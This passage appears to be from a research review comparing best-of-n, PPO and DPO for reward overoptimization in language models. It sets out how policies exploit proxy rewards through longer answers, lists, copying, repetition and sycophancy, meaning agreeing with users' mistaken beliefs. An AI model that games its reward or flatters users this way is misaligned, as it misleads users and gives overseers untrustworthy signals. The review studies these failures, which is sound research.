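| Amini and colleagues, movie reviews | Best-of-n, PPO, offline DPO | None; graded by the optimized reward | Not given | Best-of-n | Impossible to measure | Impossible to test |
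| Rafailov and colleagues, sentiment | PPO, DPO | True reward | Not given | DPO | Not given | None reported |

Only the first row can support a claim about peaks, and it includes neither best-of-n nor PPO. The other rows mainly compare efficiency before any decline.

### Whether tuning explains the differences

PPO has many training settings, and a poorly tuned run can increase KL without gaining much reward. Amini and colleagues used a software library's default PPO settings in their movie-review experiment. In the 2023 sentiment experiment, DPO achieved more true reward than PPO at equal KL. It did so even when PPO trained on the true reward, which proxy errors can't explain. In theory the two methods have the same optimal policy, so PPO must have optimized poorly in these runs.

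*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) is the best-known response to such comparisons. Tang and colleagues describe it as focusing on improvements to PPO's implementation, but it also argues that DPO has a weakness that does not depend on how well PPO is tuned. Its example resembles the three-response example above, except that the reference policy never produces the response missing from the data. DPO's loss allows a policy that mostly returns that response, but PPO's KL penalty for that policy would be infinite. A language model gives almost every response some probability, so in practice the penalty would be large but finite.

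Comparisons that don't match KL can't show which method begins to overoptimize at a lower KL. *OpenRLHF* (2024) reports that carefully implemented PPO beat the fine-tuned starting model 63.5% of the time, compared with 60.1% for DPO. With only 160 prompts, each figure has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, DPO did better than PPO because the PPO run had overoptimized severely. The paper concludes that DPO avoids reward overoptimization by not using a reward model, but a DPO run could be past its own peak and still beat a PPO run that is far past its peak.

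Choosing a KL limit is also a form of tuning. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) adjusted PPO's penalty to keep KL below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that. It lists a single β of 0.1 for DPO. PPO therefore benefited from a search for a good KL limit, and its results might have looked much worse at a higher KL.

Tang and colleagues' tuning mostly favored offline training, which did worse. They pooled offline runs over several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, but used one online configuration, which earlier work had tuned on the summary task. Online training still did better on the other three tasks. However, they didn't equalize computation, and online training needs more because it also has to sample responses and train a proxy. A developer with a fixed compute budget might use the difference to train a larger offline policy, but the gap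 narrows slowly as policies grow, which suggests that this would close only part of it.

Model size can also change how the methods rank. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions and found that some rankings reversed between models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It also found that an online method related to GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters. The leads measured on small models in the KL comparisons may therefore not hold at other sizes.

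Some of the difference between DPO and PPO may remain however they are tuned. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two can have different optimal policies if a condition implicit in DPO's derivation fails. In that case, widening the margin on a preference pair beyond its value at the RLHF optimum lowers DPO's loss, so DPO moves away from that optimum. This step depends on the labels favoring the wider margin. If a pair had enough labels in both directions, too wide a margin would raise the loss again. The proof shows that better optimization alone needn't make the methods agree, but it doesn't show which one will have the higher gold reward at a given KL.

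## Which degenerate behaviors each method produces

When the gold score falls, responses may have become too long, too eager to agree with the user, or repetitive, but the score alone doesn't show what went wrong. Few studies have counted these behaviors at equal KL, so a difference between two methods may only reflect how far each policy had moved from its starting model.

### Which flaws each method can reach

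Best-of-n can return only responses that the reference policy actually writes. If a flaw appears in a share p of those responses, the chance that at least one of n draws has it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a flaw appears in one of every thousand responses, the chance that at least one of n samples contains it is 6% at n = 64 and 63% at n = 1,000. For a flaw that appears once in a million responses, the chance is 0.1% at n = 1,000. Best-of-n usually returns the flaw less often than this, because the flawed response must also have the highest proxy reward of the n samples.

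PPO and direct methods change the probabilities themselves, so a rare flaw can become common. Raising its share from p to q takes a KL divergence of at least

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

and exactly this much if the policy changes in no other way. At 6.2 nats, half of a trained policy's responses could have the once-in-a-million flaw. Best-of-n at the same KL uses about 1,350 samples and returns the flaw at most 0.14% of the time.

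PPO learns from its own samples, so it can reinforce a flaw only after sampling it or something similar. Offline DPO can reinforce a flaw without encountering anything like it. In the tree experiment described earlier, probability moved to sequences that were not in the preference pair.

### Length under PPO and best-of-n

Longer responses are the best-documented exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models with three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to open questions), Stack (technical questions, with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (assistant dialogues with synthetic labels). They grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and compared proxy rewards before and after PPO within each range. Any gain within a range must come from something other than length. For comparison, they also ran PPO with a reward based only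 on length and tried returning the longest of eight samples.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average length, longest of 8 samples | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
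| Win rate, longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, only 2% of PPO's reward gain came from anything other than longer answers. This estimate is uncertain because few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths, but the share was still only 15% in a run with three times the KL penalty, whose answers stayed much shorter. Stack answers were already close to the length limit, which left PPO less room to gain reward by lengthening them.

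The length-only reward produced about the same win rates as the learned proxy. The judge, a panel of simulated annotators, may favor long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the policy trained only for length averaged 118 tokens but had a higher win rate than the longest of eight samples, which averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helps because repetitive padding is improbable under the reference policy, so the penalty pushes the policy to fill the extra space with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length-only policy on RLCD grew from 98 to 163 tokens, and its win rate fell from 64% to 51%.

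The longest of eight samples also gives the maximum length that best-of-8 can add with any reward model. That maximum is more than PPO added on RLCD but far less than it added on WebGPT. If the lengths of answers to each WebGPT question are roughly normally distributed, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 29 tokens. PPO's gain of 130 tokens would then require at least 10 nats of KL divergence, and best-of-n would need well over 100,000 samples to match it.

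This comparison isn't made at equal KL. When Mudgal and colleagues used length as the reward and did compare at equal KL, best-of-n increased length more than PPO did. Best-of-n is therefore not inherently resistant to length exploitation. In practice it adds less length mainly because people usually draw too few samples.

### Length under DPO

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same exploit in DPO, which has no separate reward model. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. The preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. DPO's responses were about twice as long as both the preferred and the rejected ones, and a smaller β made them even longer.

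In a dialogue run with β = 0.1, responses grew to almost twice the length of the reference policy's within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate was already at its highest. Length and KL kept rising over the rest of the two epochs, but the win rate didn't improve. GPT-4, the judge, is known to favor longer responses, so the early growth in length may have raised the win rate.

To counter this, Park and colleagues subtract α times the response's length from the reward in the KL-penalized objective. The DPO loss then becomes

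−log σ(βΔ + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

where Δ is the usual margin and |y| is a response's length in tokens. If the preferred response is longer, the length term already explains part of the preference, and the policy has less reason to change. In the same dialogue setting, the corrected run kept improving for two epochs. It ended with a higher win rate than standard DPO, at less than 40% of the KL and a little over half the length.

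KL and length were only weakly related. Some corrected runs with a small β produced responses of the same average length as standard DPO with β = 0.5, but had a higher KL and win rates up to almost 20% higher.

In their 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues applied this correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries and plotted win rate against KL with and without it, which allows a comparison at equal KL. The correction changed the shape of the curve, but win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse. At low KL, the corrected model did worse than the standard one. The steady improvement that Park and colleagues saw doesn't contradict this, because their corrected run was on a different task and covered much less KL than their standard run, so it may have stopped before its peak.

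Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much the implicit reward depends on length. For each checkpoint, they sampled responses to held-out prompts and fitted

log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] = γ|y| + error

where γ is a fitted coefficient. Length explained a larger share of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. It also explained more under tighter KL budgets, at every model size. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity, or little room to move, relies more on simple features such as length.

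This is compatible with the finding that a smaller β, which allows more KL, gives longer responses, because the regression measures length's share of the variation, not length itself. As KL grows, responses can keep getting longer while other changes to the policy grow faster. Length could therefore be the main exploit at low KL but only one of several by the time quality declines, which would explain why correcting for length doesn't remove the decline.

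### Lists, copying and missing numbers

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested both best-of-n and PPO, but counted stylistic changes only during PPO training. In the preference data for helpful dialogues, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After PPO, about 50% of responses did. Reddit summaries roughly doubled in length, and so did the longest string of characters they shared with the original post, which was the measure of copying.

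A third task used a reward for factual consistency instead of human preferences. PPO then made news summaries shorter and more likely to leave out numbers. Short, vague summaries contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Whether PPO makes text longer or shorter therefore depends on the reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these habits over training steps rather than KL, which they report in separate plots. PPO reached much higher KL than best-of-n, but a policy doesn't need a high KL to produce many more lists. Raising their share of responses from 8% to 50% takes only 0.6 nats if nothing else about the policy changes. If every prompt had an 8% chance of producing a list, at least one of 32 samples would contain one 93% of the time. In practice, lists probably cluster on prompts that suit them, which would make the chance lower for other prompts. Still, best-of-32, the largest n in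 their dialogue tests, could have returned many more lists than the reference policy if the proxy favored them.

PPO also produced these habits when it was run against ensembles of five reward models, each pretrained with a different random seed, because all five models rewarded them. An ensemble worked better against errors that only one member made. In one example, a single reward model gave an off-topic reply an above-average score, and the ensemble corrected the score. The paper gives no count of off-topic replies.

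### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, even when it isn't true. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured three forms of it: giving more favorable feedback on a text the user claims to like, changing an answer to fit the user's guess, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. They optimized against the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2. Best-of-n, with n up to 32, made the model less likely to adopt a user's guess or repeat the mistake about the poem. Reinforcement learning made the model's feedback more biased toward texts the user claimed to like, and made it repeat the mistake about the poem more often.

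The poem results went in opposite directions with the same reward model. However, best-of-n sampled from a version of Claude 1.3, while the reinforcement learning was Claude 2's training run, with its own mix of prompts. Sharma and colleagues don't plot either result against KL divergence. Best-of-32 is at most 2.5 nats from its reference policy, and the reinforcement learning may have gone much further.

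*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a condition that could produce such a reversal. The paper shows that both best-of-n and KL-penalized optimization amplify a behavior if it is over-represented among the highest-reward responses. Suppose 30% of responses are sycophantic overall, with rates of 39% in the lower half by proxy reward, 20% between the median and the 99th percentile, and 60% in the top 1%. Best-of-8 rarely picks from the lower half and returns a sycophantic response 23% of the time. Best-of-1,000 almost always picks from the top 1% and returns a sycophantic response 60% of the time. Low-KL results therefore can't rule out more sycophancy at a higher KL.

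The reward model could learn to favor agreement from the preference data. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, then used those features to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though being truthful also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

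They also tested best-of-4,096 with a model prompted to agree with users' misconceptions. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model still selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. An ideal reward model that always preferred the truth would still have selected one about 25% of the time, apparently because none of the model's 4,096 responses in those cases was truthful. Because best-of-n can only choose among responses the model samples, it can fail to produce good behavior as well as bad.

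Recent evidence on whether direct methods increase sycophancy is also mixed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO, and SmolLM3 used APO, a related direct method. With each model tested on three benchmarks, preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Sycophancy rose on all three benchmarks for OLMo 3 and on none for SmolLM3, so the effect seems to depend on the model and its data.

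Most of the sycophancy was present after fine-tuning on example answers. The largest later increase came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, not from DPO or APO. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during this final stage. This study compares training stages, not policies at equal KL.

### Repetition and failure to stop

Researchers have counted repetition mostly in DPO experiments designed to reduce it. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) reports that DPO on preference pairs targeting repetition cut the repetition rate from 13–60% to 0–2% on three test sets of 25 to 30 cases each. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) used prompts that often trigger repetition. After similar training, a 7-billion-parameter model still repeated itself in 3.6% of responses and a 29-billion-parameter model in 8.7%. Neither result compares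 methods at equal KL.

DPO can reduce repetition but make responses longer and less accurate. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), DPO on a 27-billion-parameter model lowered the share of responses that repeated themselves or hit the length limit from 11.9% to 7.7%. But the average response grew from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens, and accuracy on 300 grade-school math problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. Fine-tuning on selected clean responses before DPO restored the accuracy. A separate run with only 218 preference pairs made repetition worse.

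DPO can also cause repetition when the training goal is unrelated. *TD-DPO* (2026) used DPO to reduce sycophancy in conversations about autism therapy. The DPO models became more prone to loops and gave a lower probability to the token that ends a response. This may be because both responses in a preference pair normally finish with the same end token, so lowering the rejected response's probability can also make the model less likely to stop. The paper's modified loss changed the probabilities of tokens shared by the two responses less than DPO did, and the probability of stopping stayed close to that of the model before preference training.

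Keeping preferred responses probable doesn't reliably prevent degenerate behavior. Razin and colleagues found that adding a likelihood term to DPO prevented a drop in refusals. But in *DeLoop* (2026), which trains agents not to repeat the same action, a similar term raised the loop rate from 19.0% to 42.1% on one training set and from 34.7% to 37.3% on another. If the preferred examples also contain some repetition, making them more probable could reinforce it.

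Comparable counts for PPO are scarce. The basic GRPO run in *Pressure, What Pressure?* had the opposite problem and learned to stop too early.

### Data, reward model or optimizer

Length exploitation comes largely from the preference data. On Reddit summaries, preferred responses were only 8% longer than rejected ones, yet PPO and DPO, two very different optimizers, both roughly doubled the length. The PPO and DPO studies used different models and didn't match KL.

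Singhal and colleagues tested the role of the data more directly by balancing the preference pairs so that longer responses no longer won more often. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the original model had learned little besides length. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, which suggests that the reward model there was picking up length in some other way.

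Simple statistics on the preference data won't always reveal an inherited exploit. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, yet the trained reward models still gave lists higher scores. A judge trained on the same data may make the same error. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, PPO showed more overoptimization when judged by PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data, than when judged by a large reward model that had.

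*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* describes DPO's overoptimization as overfitting to the training set, and PPO's as exploiting a reward model on unfamiliar responses. Park and colleagues' results on length don't fit this distinction. They found that length explained little of the variation in DPO's implicit reward on the preference data, but 30–46% of it on the policy's own responses. The length bias appeared mainly on text outside the training data, as it does with a separate reward model.

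The DPO loss may add a length bias of its own. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimization is sensitive to response length, and reports that a modified loss shortened responses by 10–40% while improving performance. One likely reason for this sensitivity is that a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response can contribute more to the margin.

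The failures most specific to an optimizer are behaviors that the training data penalize or don't cover. DPO, for example, can make a model less likely to end its responses, or less likely to refuse after training on pairs in which both responses are refusals. Best-of-n can't create such failures because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the reference policy fails to stop in one of every 1,000 responses, best-of-64 returns such a response at most about 6% of the time, even if the reward model always scores it highest.
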